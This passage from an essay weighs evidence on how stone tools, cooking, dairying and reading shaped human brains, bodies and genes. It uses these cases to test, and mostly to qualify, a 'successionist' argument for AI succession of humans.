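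A technique can stay the same because each generation learns it from the last, or because it is easy enough for people to keep reinventing. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *What explains the long stasis of Oldowan sites?*, doubts that Namorotukunan shows much stability, because the site's three layers record three brief moments in 300,000 years. He compares it to a place where chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. The chimpanzees might disappear for a long time, return without the habit and later invent it again. Archaeologists who found only the stones would see the same technique each time.

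Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for such interruptions across Africa. They compiled 91 dated Oldowan sites and found four gaps in the record, each about 90,000 to 180,000 years long. They then tested whether each gap was surprisingly long, given the spacing of the five or ten sites on one side of it. No gap was surprising at the usual 5% threshold, though the most unusual came close, at 7%. They conclude that hominins probably passed on toolmaking as a single tradition, but concede that repeated loss and reinvention could have left the same record. Even the shortest gap spans more than 3,000 generations, so a group could have forgotten the craft and rediscovered it many times without leaving a detectable break.

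### How people learn to knap

Researchers can't tell from stone tools alone how hominins learned to make them, so they have taught living people to do it. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues ran the largest such experiment with 184 students at the University of St Andrews and reported it in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015). Each student had five minutes to learn how to strike flakes from a lump of flint, then made as many good flakes as possible from a fresh lump, and then taught the next student in a chain. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain. The researchers paid students more for making better flakes and, where teaching was allowed, for having more successful pupils.

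The chains differed in what tutors could do. These are the estimated results for the first student in a chain:

| What the learner had to go on | Usable flakes made | Chance that a strike produced one |
|---|---|---|
| the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 3% |
| watching the tutor work | 18.3 | 4% |
| a tutor who could also slow down and adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 6% |
| the same, with gestures | 21.7 | 7% |
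| the same, with speech | 25.2 | 10% |

Novices who watched someone knap stone did hardly better than those who saw only the finished flakes, perhaps because the blow is too fast for a novice to see what matters. Teaching helped, especially when tutors could talk. Speech let them name things that are hard to point at, such as the angle between the surface they strike and the face of the stone. But the benefits faded quickly as each student taught the next. By the fifth student in a chain, even those who could talk did about as well as those who had seen only finished flakes.

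Morgan and colleagues think this pattern could explain how language evolved. If nothing short of full speech had helped, natural selection would not have favoured the simpler kinds of teaching that came before it. Because each step brought some benefit, hominins who relied on stone tools could have gradually evolved better teaching. Better teaching would then have allowed harder techniques, which would have made teaching even more valuable. The long Oldowan standstill also fits this account, since hominins who learned mainly by watching would have lost most improvements before they could spread.

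When the study appeared, Morgan said in Popular Archaeology's *Earliest Known Stone Tools Planted the Seeds of Communication and Language* that stone tools "actually drove" human evolution. The experiment supports a weaker claim. Its participants already had modern brains and a lifetime of using language, so they could be expected to learn best by talking. The researchers did not measure whether better flakes would have led to more surviving children. The learning period was very short for a craft that takes years to master, and the researchers concede that the groups might have converged with longer practice. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* points out that a trained tutor taught a novice in only six to eight trials per condition, and questions how much speech added. Above all, the results concern communication, and a species could evolve better communication without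 a much larger brain.

### What practice does to the brain

Brain scans link toolmaking to the brain more directly. *Culture, Mind, and Brain in Human Evolution* (2020) concludes that stone tools "likely helped to shape" human evolution, and cites a 2014 training study by Erin Hecht, Dietrich Stout and colleagues. The researchers scanned a small group of volunteers before, during and after a two-year course in making Palaeolithic tools. During the most intensive training, the volunteers' white matter changed. White matter consists of the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, and these changes were in pathways between the parietal lobe, which helps to guide the hands, and frontal areas involved in planning and language. The changes were greater in people who had practised longer, and partly reversed when training eased off.

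The study shows that knapping relies on particular brain circuits, some of which also serve language. If some hominins were born with circuits better suited to the task, and if skilled knappers had more surviving children, selection could have strengthened those circuits. But the volunteers' brains changed through practice, and their children will not inherit those changes, so the study does not show that selection acted on these circuits. It also examined the brain's wiring more than its overall size.

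### Reinventing the flake

Participants in both kinds of experiment had been taught to knap. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested whether teaching was necessary. They put 28 people, one at a time, in a room with a granite block, a river cobble, a half-sphere of glass and a box that held a reward and was tied shut with a taut rope. Participants had four hours, and nobody mentioned stone tools. A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 of them had known nothing about how to knap.

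All 25 participants began knapping anyway, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it without further prompting. On average, they first tried knapping after about 20 minutes. Most had already tried other methods, such as pounding the rope or picking its fibres apart. Two participants had never heard of stone tools, and each made a cutting tool within 24 minutes. Together, the participants reinvented all four of the main techniques that archaeologists attribute to early toolmakers.

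The test was easier than toolmaking on the savannah. Glass half-spheres break well, the rope gave people an obvious reason to want a sharp edge, and modern adults know that broken glass cuts. The flakes also differed slightly from real Oldowan ones, in ways typical of beginners. The largest uncertainty is whether hominins with brains a third the size of ours could have done the same. Evidence from living apes is mixed. Snyder and colleagues cite an experiment in which untrained orangutans used one of the four techniques, but chimpanzees in another study did not make or use flaked stone tools (*Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*).

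These results are consistent with those of Morgan and colleagues. People can work out how to make a flake alone, but they learn faster when taught. Selection could still have favoured good teachers and learners if time mattered, as it would for a hungry hominin with a carcass and competitors nearby. But the Oldowan flakes are no longer evidence in themselves that anyone taught or copied the technique.

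Tennie and colleagues distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing where or with what to do it. A young hominin might learn from others where the good stone was and which carcasses were worth cutting, then work out the flaking alone. Living apes learn socially in much this way. This would produce what the researchers call a minimal culture, in which being around others makes a technique more common but nobody copies the technique itself. Others have argued that early toolmaking was so dangerous, slow or wasteful of good stone that selection must have favoured copying. Tennie and colleagues reviewed each of these arguments and found them weak for the Oldowan and even for the early Acheulean.

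### When culture began to accumulate

Cumulative culture by definition produces things that no single person could reinvent, so if individuals could reinvent the earliest tools, it must have begun later. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when tools became too complex for one person to reinvent. They compared the complexity of toolmaking sequences across the whole record with what is possible without cumulative culture, which they estimated from the tools of other primates and experiments with human knappers. Stone tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago and then became much more complex.

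Other evidence points to roughly the same period. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions controlled fire, hearths and hafted tools, which have a stone blade fixed to a handle. Hafting is a good sign of accumulated knowledge because it combines several crafts. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people could hardly learn hafting, especially the use of adhesive, just by watching.

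The date of 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest plausible start. A tradition has to accumulate before it exceeds what one person could invent, and the method can detect it only after that. Wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive, so hominins may have had elaborate crafts that left no trace. Morgan and colleagues think that even the first handaxes, 1.7 million years ago, required some teaching. But nobody has yet found early tools that a single inventive hominin clearly could not have devised.

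The timing is a problem for the theory that culture drove brain growth. By 600,000 years ago brains had already reached about 1,200 cm³, so most of the growth had happened before the first clear signs of cumulative culture. Either a simpler kind of culture was responsible, or cumulative culture began long before it became visible in stone tools, or brains grew mainly for other reasons and cumulative culture came later, partly as a result. Even Waring and Wood, who favour the theory, describe something like the last possibility when they interpret the later acceleration in toolmaking as a sign that the inherited capacity for culture had grown. Cumulative culture could still have driven the last of the growth, and it could have reshaped the brain in ways that aren't visible in skulls.

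### Did tools enlarge the brain?

People who say that tools made the human brain may mean that tools accompanied its growth, selected for it, or caused it.

It is well established that tools broadly accompanied brain growth in our own line. Morgan and colleagues note that brain size increased after the Oldowan appeared, as we would expect if tools had an effect. But the small-brained toolmakers show that toolmaking did not always lead to a larger brain. Tools and brain growth may also have had a common cause, such as a drying climate, which could have favoured both tools and intelligence.

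For tools to have selected for larger brains, hominins must have differed in toolmaking ability partly because of inherited differences in brain size, and the better toolmakers must have left more descendants. This is plausible, since sharp flakes gave access to meat and marrow, but the evidence is indirect. The training study links toolmaking to particular brain circuits and the St Andrews experiment links it to teaching, but neither links it to brain size or to how many children toolmakers had.

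A rough calculation shows why the fossils can't settle the matter. The standard equation for the response to selection is

R = h²S

Here R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, S is the difference between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation, and h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variation that responds to selection. The brain grew by about 900 cm³ over three million years, or some 120,000 generations of 25 years, so R was about 0.0075 cm³. If h² was 0.5, S needed to be only 0.015 cm³, about a third of a drop of water. Growth was uneven, so selection must sometimes have been stronger, but a very slight advantage would still have been enough. Toolmaking could have supplied that advantage, as could many other things.

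The claim that *tools caused brain growth* is the least supported, because it implies that the brain would not have grown nearly as much without them. *The origins of language in teaching* offers an argument that could be used in its favour. It reasons that an outside force such as a changing climate should have pushed other primates towards learned communication too, whereas our ancestors created their own conditions through their tools and foraging methods. The same reasoning could apply to brain size, but it doesn't single out tools. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius give the leading role to the way hunter-gatherers live, sharing food, moving often between camps and cooperating with people outside their families. In their view, this social life gave people more chances to watch, teach and specialise, and selection then favoured minds that made good use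 of those chances. Larger brains also need a great deal of energy, so a better diet may have been necessary whatever advantage intelligence gave.

This evidence supports a modest version of the first step in the successionist's argument. Tools were part of the conditions in which the human brain evolved, and they probably influenced it. The evidence does not show that technology has been the main driver of human evolution from the beginning.

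Judged by the three questions about AI succession, stone toolmaking looks little like a replacement. The toolmakers went on living and having children, and although several hominin species died out, tools did not take their place. A handaxe could not make another handaxe, so the technology lasted only while hominins kept making it. The makers had less power to change course, because although they could throw away a bad flake, they could not have noticed brains growing by a hundredth of a cubic centimetre in a generation. Tennie and colleagues suggest that by about 300,000 years ago some hominins could no longer do without stone tools.

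## Cooking, milk drinking and the human body

Our ancestors may have come to need other technologies besides stone tools. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking changed the human body so much that people now need cooked food. Milk drinking changed the body in a smaller way, by favouring a gene variant that lets adults digest the sugar in milk. The evidence for milk drinking's effect is much better, because old pots preserve traces of milk and old bones preserve the variant.

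### The cooking hypothesis

Wrangham argues that cooking softens food and makes it easier to digest, so people get more energy from a meal with less chewing. He thinks that *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, lived on cooked food, and that the extra energy allowed it to evolve a larger brain. *Burn Selection*, an article on how fire injuries have affected human evolution, lists smaller jaws and a short gut among the early changes that suggest cooking.

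Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long our ancestors would have had to eat each day to run a large brain on raw food. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, compared with about 9% in other primates. They put its cost at 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, and used a standard formula for the cost of the body. To estimate how fast primates take in energy, they divided the energy needs of 11 species, from marmosets to gorillas, by the hours each species spends feeding. Together these figures give the hours of feeding a primate needs each day:

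H = (70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N) / (25.4 × M^0.526)

M is body weight in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The numerator is the energy the animal needs in a day, and the denominator is the energy it takes in per hour of eating. A person who weighs 70 kilograms and has 86 billion neurons needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. A primate of that weight takes in about 237 kilocalories per hour of eating, so the person would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day.

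Gorillas feed for nearly 8 hours a day on average, and for up to 10 in extreme conditions. By the same method, *Homo habilis* and the australopiths would have needed a little over 7 hours and *Homo erectus* more than 8. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* probably could not have fed itself on raw food, and that cooking solved the problem.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of hourly intake. The 11 species live mostly on plants, while *Homo erectus* also ate meat and had stone tools to cut it up. National Geographic pointed out in its report on the study that a move to animal protein and fat might explain larger brains without cooking. Wrangham disagreed, but said settling the matter would take more research, including estimates of how fast primates can digest raw animal food.

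Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, redid the calculation with an intake of 500 kilocalories an hour and found that five to six hours a day was enough, even allowing for a more active body. They based the higher intake partly on the San of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania, who obtain between 2,140 and 3,000 kilocalories in three to five hours of foraging. But these people cook, so their figures already include whatever cooking adds and can't show how well a forager would do on raw food.

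Experiments on mice have given conflicting results. In a 2011 study that Wrangham helped to run, mice got more energy from cooked meat and tubers than from raw. Cornélio and colleagues repeated the test with beef and found no benefit after four days, although the mice on cooked meat ate more. They didn't test tubers, so cooking may still have helped early humans get more energy from starchy roots. They think stone tools better explain the extra energy, since cutting and pounding food also reduces chewing.

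### When people controlled fire

If *Homo erectus* needed cooked food, it needed fire nearly every day. Early humans probably began by taking fire from natural blazes, then learned to keep it going, and only later learned to make it. Lightning fires are often seasonal, so using them occasionally would not have been enough for a body that depended on cooking.

Some of the earliest possible traces of fire use, about 1.5 million years old, come from open ground in Kenya, where wildfires are hard to rule out. At one of the sites, Chesowanja, lumps of baked clay lay among stone tools and animal remains. According to *The discovery of fire by humans*, the clay could have come from a natural fire nearby.

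Caves give better evidence. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the bones of small mammals that owls ate and coughed up in a South African cave. Burnt bone glows red under blue light when viewed through a red filter. The researchers tested 32 white and grey bones from the older of two layers this way, and all had been burnt. Infrared spectroscopy gave the same result. The layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, and other dating evidence favours the early end of that range. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so hominins probably carried the fire in. The researchers found no evidence of cooking and think the hominins let the fire burn out.

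Stronger evidence of controlled fire begins about 790,000 years ago at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where people seem to have used the same hearths repeatedly. Even then, such sites are rare. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022) detected fire at another Israeli site that had no visible signs of it, so archaeologists may have missed many early fires.

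The oldest good evidence that people could make fire comes from Barnham in Suffolk, England. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch et al., 2025) describes a patch of reddened silt about half a metre across, on a buried land surface more than 400,000 years old. Four heat-cracked handaxes lay close by. When the researchers heated similar sediment in the laboratory, the closest magnetic match came after 12 or more four-hour firings, which suggests that people kept returning to the same hearth. They also found two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. More than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region included no pyrite, so people had probably brought it to Barnham.

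The pyrite suggests that people made fire at Barnham, but neither piece came from the hearth. One lay among heated flints about 45 metres away, and the other was on the surface of the old soil and may have moved. The next oldest direct evidence of fire-making, from Neanderthal sites in France, is only about 50,000 years old. The soil at Barnham has dissolved any burnt bone, so we can't tell what people cooked there. The fire-makers may not have been our ancestors. Josh Davis of the Natural History Museum, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, reports that they were probably early Neanderthals, based on a skull of similar age from Swanscombe in Kent.

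The fire record fits a late version of the cooking hypothesis better than Wrangham's early one. Cornélio and colleagues found that the largest known brains of successive hominin species grew steadily over four million years, and that including the evidence for fire did not explain this growth any better. Traces of many early fires could have vanished, so this doesn't refute Wrangham, but his hypothesis requires daily cooking about a million years before the first strong evidence of controlled fire. Davis and colleagues suggest that cooking may have contributed to brain growth between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. By then brains were already close to their present size, so cooking would have supported only the last part of the increase.

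### How a practice becomes a condition of survival

Whenever regular cooking began, it could have made people dependent on it in a few steps. People who ate soft, cooked food no longer needed such large teeth or such a long gut. Selection stopped maintaining the larger sizes, and may have favoured smaller teeth and guts that took less energy to grow and run. Their descendants coped less well with raw food, which made fire even more valuable.

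If the feeding-hours calculation is even roughly right, a larger brain would also have made cooking harder for later generations to give up. *Homo habilis* could have gone back to raw food after losing its fire, because it would have needed to feed for only about as many hours a day as an orangutan does. A modern human perhaps could not, because eating enough raw food would take more than nine hours a day and leave little time for anything else.

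*Burn Selection* notes that every known preindustrial society could make fire or at least keep it going. We would expect this if people depend on cooking, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a practice can be universal without being necessary. Finding healthy people who eat only raw food today wouldn't settle the question either, because they can buy farmed fruit, nuts and oil all year round, which a Stone Age forager could not.

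If humans have relied on fire for cooking for hundreds of thousands of years, successionists can fairly say that depending on a technology to survive is not new, and that depending on AI would not be unnatural for that reason alone. But the people who depended on fire still lit it and ate the food themselves. Once they could make it, as people at Barnham probably could, any group with flint, pyrite and dry tinder could replace a fire that went out. People who depended on AI systems that only a few companies could run would be much less secure.

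Dependence also makes a bad decision harder to reverse. People who cooked roots did not choose smaller teeth for later generations, and by the time teeth had shrunk it was too late to undo the change. Some people suspect that modern medicine, such as caesarean birth, creates similar dependence. In each case, it is reasonable to ask whether people could manage without the technology if it failed, as well as whether it helps them now.

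### How fast a gene for drinking milk can spread

Babies digest milk with lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the main sugar in milk. Most people, like most other mammals, make much less lactase as they grow up. If they then drink milk, undigested lactose can give them cramps, wind and diarrhoea. Some people keep making the enzyme as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europe the trait comes mainly from a single gene variant, and one copy from either parent is enough to produce it.

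A simple model shows how dairying could have made such a variant common. Let p be the variant's share of all copies of the gene in the population, c the share of people who keep dairy animals, and s the advantage of the variant among them. If s is 0.05, carriers in dairying families raise 5% more surviving children than people in such families who lack the variant. The change in p over one generation is about

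Δp = c·s·p(1 − p)²

Multiplying c by s gives the average advantage across the population. The change also depends on p because a rare variant has few carriers to pass it on. The last factor, (1 − p)², is the share of people with no copy of the variant, who are the only people carriers have an advantage over.

If s = 0.05 and everyone keeps dairy animals, a variant at 1% frequency gains only a twentieth of a percentage point per generation, while one at 33% gains about three-quarters of a point. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 112 generations, or roughly 3,100 years at 28 years per generation. It takes twice as long if only half the population keeps dairy animals. By comparison, Iowa's farmers took 13 years to switch to hybrid corn.

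Ancient DNA gives estimates of the real advantage. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, fitted curves of steady selection to samples from 1,770 ancient people in Europe and Asia:

| Region | Estimated advantage per generation | Variant's share of gene copies today |
|---|---|---|
| British Isles | 1 to 6.3% | 75% |
| Baltic region | 1.2 to 3.9% | 58% |
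| Rhine and Danube | 0.6 to 2.5% | 40% |
| Mediterranean Europe | 0.7 to 2.1% | 26% |
| Central Asia | 0.4 to 1.8% | 9% |
| South-west Asia | 0.2 to 3.3% | 5% |

The estimated advantage for all the regions together is 1.1 to 1.7%. An advantage of 5% is therefore plausible only in the British Isles, where the ancient samples included just nine copies of the variant. In the simple model, a variant with an advantage of 1.4% takes about 400 generations to rise in frequency from 1% to 50%. That is around 11,000 years, roughly as long as people have kept animals for milk.

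Researchers keep revising their estimates of the strength and timing of this selection as they analyse more ancient DNA. Starchy foods may also have changed human genes. Kasser and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of ancient DNA which suggest that people gained extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, after they took up farming.

### Famine, disease and milk

In the model, the variant spreads faster where more people keep dairy animals. Evershed and colleagues tested a similar prediction using 6,899 residues of animal fat from pottery at 554 sites in Europe and south-west Asia. The carbon in a residue shows whether the fat came from milk. They let the strength of selection rise and fall with the share of milk fats at each place and time, then compared the results with ancient DNA. Varying selection in this way explained the spread of the variant no better than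 assuming the same selection everywhere since farming began. Simulations had shown that their method could detect a link if there was one.

The timing is also odd if ordinary milk drinking drove selection. Europeans used milk widely from the start of farming, when hardly any adults could digest lactose. The earliest known carrier of the variant that lets adults digest it lived around 4700 BC, and the variant didn't become reasonably common until about 2000 BC.

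One possible reason is that lacking the genetic variant for lactase persistence is at worst a nuisance for most healthy people. Evershed and colleagues studied about 337,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Of those without lactase persistence, 92% mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had. In China, where few people have lactase persistence, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades.

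Diarrhoea from drinking milk could have been much more dangerous in prehistory. It can kill someone who is already badly malnourished, and people were more likely to drink fresh milk when other food ran out. Infections would have made the fluid loss worse, and they spread more easily as people lived closer together and among animals. Selection for the ability to digest milk in adulthood might therefore have been strong during famines and epidemics but weak at other times.

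To test this, the researchers used more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes and settlement density. They treated sudden changes in population as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection varied with population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

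These differences are large, but they compare particular models, so they don't mean that famine is 689 times more likely to be the cause. Neither measure records famine or disease directly. A model based on sunlight also did better than one with constant selection, which fits an older theory that milk helped northerners absorb enough calcium. But sunlight varies with latitude, so this result may only reflect how the variant spread across the continent.

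These findings weaken the textbook example of a feedback loop between genes and culture, in which milk drinkers with the variant thrived, relied more on milk and so strengthened selection for it. Milk use did not grow gradually from a low level as the variant spread, and in the British Isles and western France it slowly declined. Dairying still changed human genes, because the variant was no use without milk. There is much less evidence that the genetic change then led people to use more milk.

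### Who adapted, and at what cost

Human populations adapted to milk because people without the variant left fewer descendants, not because any adult gained it by drinking milk. According to the University of Exeter (2022), people without the variant were more likely to die before or during their reproductive years, especially in a famine.

The selection model gives a rough estimate of the loss. Compared with a population made up entirely of carriers, each generation loses a share of about c·s·(1 − p)² to early deaths and missing births. Dividing this by the change in p per generation leaves 1/p, and adding that up as p rises from 1% to 50% gives the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. The total loss is therefore about 3.9 times the size of one generation, or about 3,900 people in a valley with 1,000 births per generation. If selection is weaker, each generation loses fewer people but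 the losses continue for more generations, so the total stays the same. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane drew attention to this loss, known as the cost of selection, in 1957.

The calculation compares people without the variant with carriers, so it does not show that dairying killed 3,900 people in every such valley. Without milk, both groups might have fared worse, and in a famine milk could have saved many of the people it made ill. But the calculation does show that a population can end up well adapted to a practice while many of its members are harmed in the process.

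Fermenting milk into yoghurt or cheese removes much of the lactose, so a population can use milk without first evolving lactose tolerance. This is an example of cultural pre-emption. It may partly explain why dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common, but *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (Callaway 2022) reports that researchers still want a better explanation for this.

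Milk drinking is a useful precedent for successionists because it shows that a human invention can change human bodies within a few thousand years. But one gene variant replaced another without humans being replaced. People without the new variant had children with people who carried it, so their descendants could inherit it along with everything else their families passed on. AI systems can't have children with the people they displace, so those people couldn't pass on their genes in this way.

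Communities could also do without dairying more easily than without fire. Early farmers in Greece seem to have used little or no milk, though their neighbours in the Balkans used a great deal. Finns now drink more milk per person than anyone else in the world, but some of the people who took up dairying in Finland in the third millennium BC may have gone back to hunting and fishing when the climate changed.

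## Reading and the learned parts of the mind

Milk drinking changed human bodies by making a gene variant more common. A practice can also change people within a lifetime, without genetic change, and reading is the clearest example. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) dates writing to about 5,000 years ago and widespread literacy to only the past few hundred years.

Lactase persistence spread in about as much time as writing has existed, so the short history of writing does not by itself rule out genes for reading. But until recently very few people could read, and in the dairying model a variant spreads more slowly when fewer people have the practice that makes it useful. If only one person in twenty could read, a gene that gave readers a 5% advantage would take about 2,240 generations, or more than 60,000 years, to rise in frequency from 1% to 50%. A brain circuit specialised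 for reading would probably also need many genetic changes, while lactase persistence needed only one.

### Neuronal recycling

Even so, literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds more strongly to writing than to anything else they see. This patch, called the visual word form area, lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, in roughly the same place in readers of every script. People with damage there have trouble reading.

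The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen explain this area with their neuronal recycling hypothesis. They propose that learning to read takes over circuits that evolved for something else, such as recognising objects and faces. *A cultural side effect* explains that a new skill needs a "neuronal niche", meaning existing circuits that already do something similar and are flexible enough to change. If the hypothesis is right, these circuits should respond less to other things as they respond more to words.

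Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues tested this in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010) by scanning the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. Including people who learned late let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

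The better people read, the more strongly the word area responded to strings of letters. Reading skill accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response, which rose sharply with even modest skill and then levelled off. Spoken sentences also produced about twice as much activity in literate people as in illiterate people in a region that processes speech sounds. Nearly all these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, although these people used a wider network on both sides of the brain, including regions linked to slow, effortful reading.

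Learning to read seemed to do little harm to other abilities. In the word area, faces produced a weaker response in schooled readers than in illiterate people from similar social backgrounds. But each person's strongest response to faces was unaffected, and only the surrounding cortex responded less. This weaker response appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. Because the study compared different people at one time, other differences in their lives could explain some of the results. For example, responses to faces and houses elsewhere in the visual cortex seemed to depend more on whether people lived in towns than on whether they could read.

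Later studies have cast more doubt on the idea that words displace faces. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compared adults in northern India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate, and found that reading did not shrink the brain's response to faces or other objects. The study had more than 90 participants and was larger than Dehaene's, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019).

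In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school, as they learned to read. According to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, the word area grew out of cortex that had not specialised in much before. Dehaene-Lambertz and her colleagues revised the hypothesis to say that words stop the response to faces from spreading on the left side of the brain but do not take over cortex that already responds to faces.

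Words may instead take over cortex that responds to hands and arms. An earlier study that followed children from age 5 to 17 found that areas for limbs shrank while the response to words grew in the same place. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) also reports smaller limb areas in 20 adults than in 21 children aged 10 to 12. But reading may not be the cause of the shrinkage, because young children look at hands more than adults do.

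The best test of cause and effect is a randomised trial. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*. They randomly assigned children, aged about five, to study either letters or spoken language for 30 hours over two weeks. The two courses had different effects on the visual cortex. Among children who studied letters, larger increases in the response to words tended to accompany larger increases in the response to faces, the opposite of what competition between the two predicts. However, two weeks was too short to produce a word area, so competition could still appear later.

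The evidence supports the idea that reading reuses older circuits, but gives less support to the idea that other abilities suffer as a result. Some older visual habits do make learning to read harder. According to *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, people at first treat mirror images as the same thing, which is a problem for a child who has to tell b from d.

Successionists can conclude from this that culture can reorganise a brain without changing any genes, even in adulthood. But every child is born unable to read, and learns with a brain whose layout evolved for other purposes. Ghuman and colleagues think the word area is always in the same place because that part of the cortex already has connections, probably from birth, that help people name objects and match lip movements to sounds.

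### Cognitive gadgets

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that much of the human mind develops as reading does. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) compares beliefs and skills to grain and the mental processes that handle them to mills. Most theorists of cultural evolution hold that people inherit the grain through culture and the mills through genes. Heyes argues that culture also builds many of the mills, which she calls cognitive gadgets. Her examples include imitation, language and mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think and feel.

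In her account, genes provide a "starter kit" that differs only slightly from a chimpanzee's. Humans are more tolerant of one another, enjoy social rewards more, and pay attention to faces and voices from birth. They also have better memory and self-control, and learn associations faster. Children use these general abilities to build specialised ones through years of contact with other people. A gadget spreads when the people who have it teach more students, whether or not they have more children.

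Imitation shows how this could work. It is puzzling that a child can copy someone putting their hands behind their back, since she can't see herself do it. Heyes proposes that children learn to link the sight of an action with the feeling of performing it by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors, moving in time with others and having adults imitate them. Training can strengthen, abolish or reverse imitation. For example, people don't usually copy a robot's movements, but after briefly moving in step with one, they copy it as readily as they copy a person. Imitation also has the limits we would expect of learned links. People who have watched someone press a sequence of keys can repeat it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs.

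The main evidence about mindreading comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. The first group learned a new sign language when it had few signs for mental states, while a later group learned a richer version. Researchers gave both groups a false-belief test, in which people predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The first group did worse, despite being ten years older. If people learned to read minds mainly by reflecting on their own thoughts, those extra ten years should have helped the first group.

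In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024) extends the theory to how people think about what they and others ought to do. She suggests that young children follow rules through general processes that other animals share, such as learning from rewards. Later, she thinks, as adults and other children talk to them about right and wrong, they become able to reason about the rules themselves.

### The case for evolved capacities

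Nativists think that natural selection gave humans specialised mechanisms for at least some of these tasks. Many of them, including Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, also helped develop the theory of gene-culture coevolution. They argue that once groups had social rules, people who easily learned the rules did better, so selection favoured minds with a special capacity for learning them.

Their best evidence is that normative behaviour is universal and appears early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between two other people. In experimental games, adults share money with anonymous strangers they'll never meet again, and pay to punish those who don't contribute.

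Heyes replies that universality is weak evidence of a genetic origin, because every society might learn the same useful thing, as with the use of fire. She also argues that people can learn to enjoy obeying a rule for its own sake. A Victorian child who was often smiled at for standing up when an adult came in might eventually have found standing up rewarding in itself.

Nativists about mindreading point to babies and apes, whose eye movements suggest that they expect others to act on false beliefs. If they do, the ability can't depend on conversation. Heyes thinks these eye movements come from simpler processes. As evidence, she notes that a demanding second task disrupts adults' deliberate mindreading but not the quick, automatic kind. This suggests two systems, but it does not show that people acquire the deliberate one through culture.

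The evidence on imitation is also mixed. In 1977 researchers reported that newborns copy facial expressions, and some laboratories have replicated this. A large study in 2016 tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes infants copying pointless steps, such as tapping a box before opening it. This copying could be an adaptation for learning from other people, though Heyes thinks children copy because adults have rewarded them for it.

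Some of Heyes's evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites a study in which five-year-old identical twins were no more alike in mindreading than non-identical twins, and infers that genes have little influence on how children differ in it. But twin studies measure the causes of differences between people, so they can't show whether genes underlie an ability people share. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, even though most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents. The Nicaraguan study shows that people need language to do well on the test, but an evolved ability can also need experience to develop, just as sight doesn't develop normally without light.

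Nativists make a similar mistake when they treat the heritability of disorders such as autism as evidence that mindreading is innate. Dyslexia is also partly heritable, yet nobody thinks reading evolved genetically. *Reading-specific region differs in the dyslexic brain, Stanford-led study finds* (Digitale, 2026) reports that children with dyslexia have a smaller word area or none, and that tutoring partly closes the gap.

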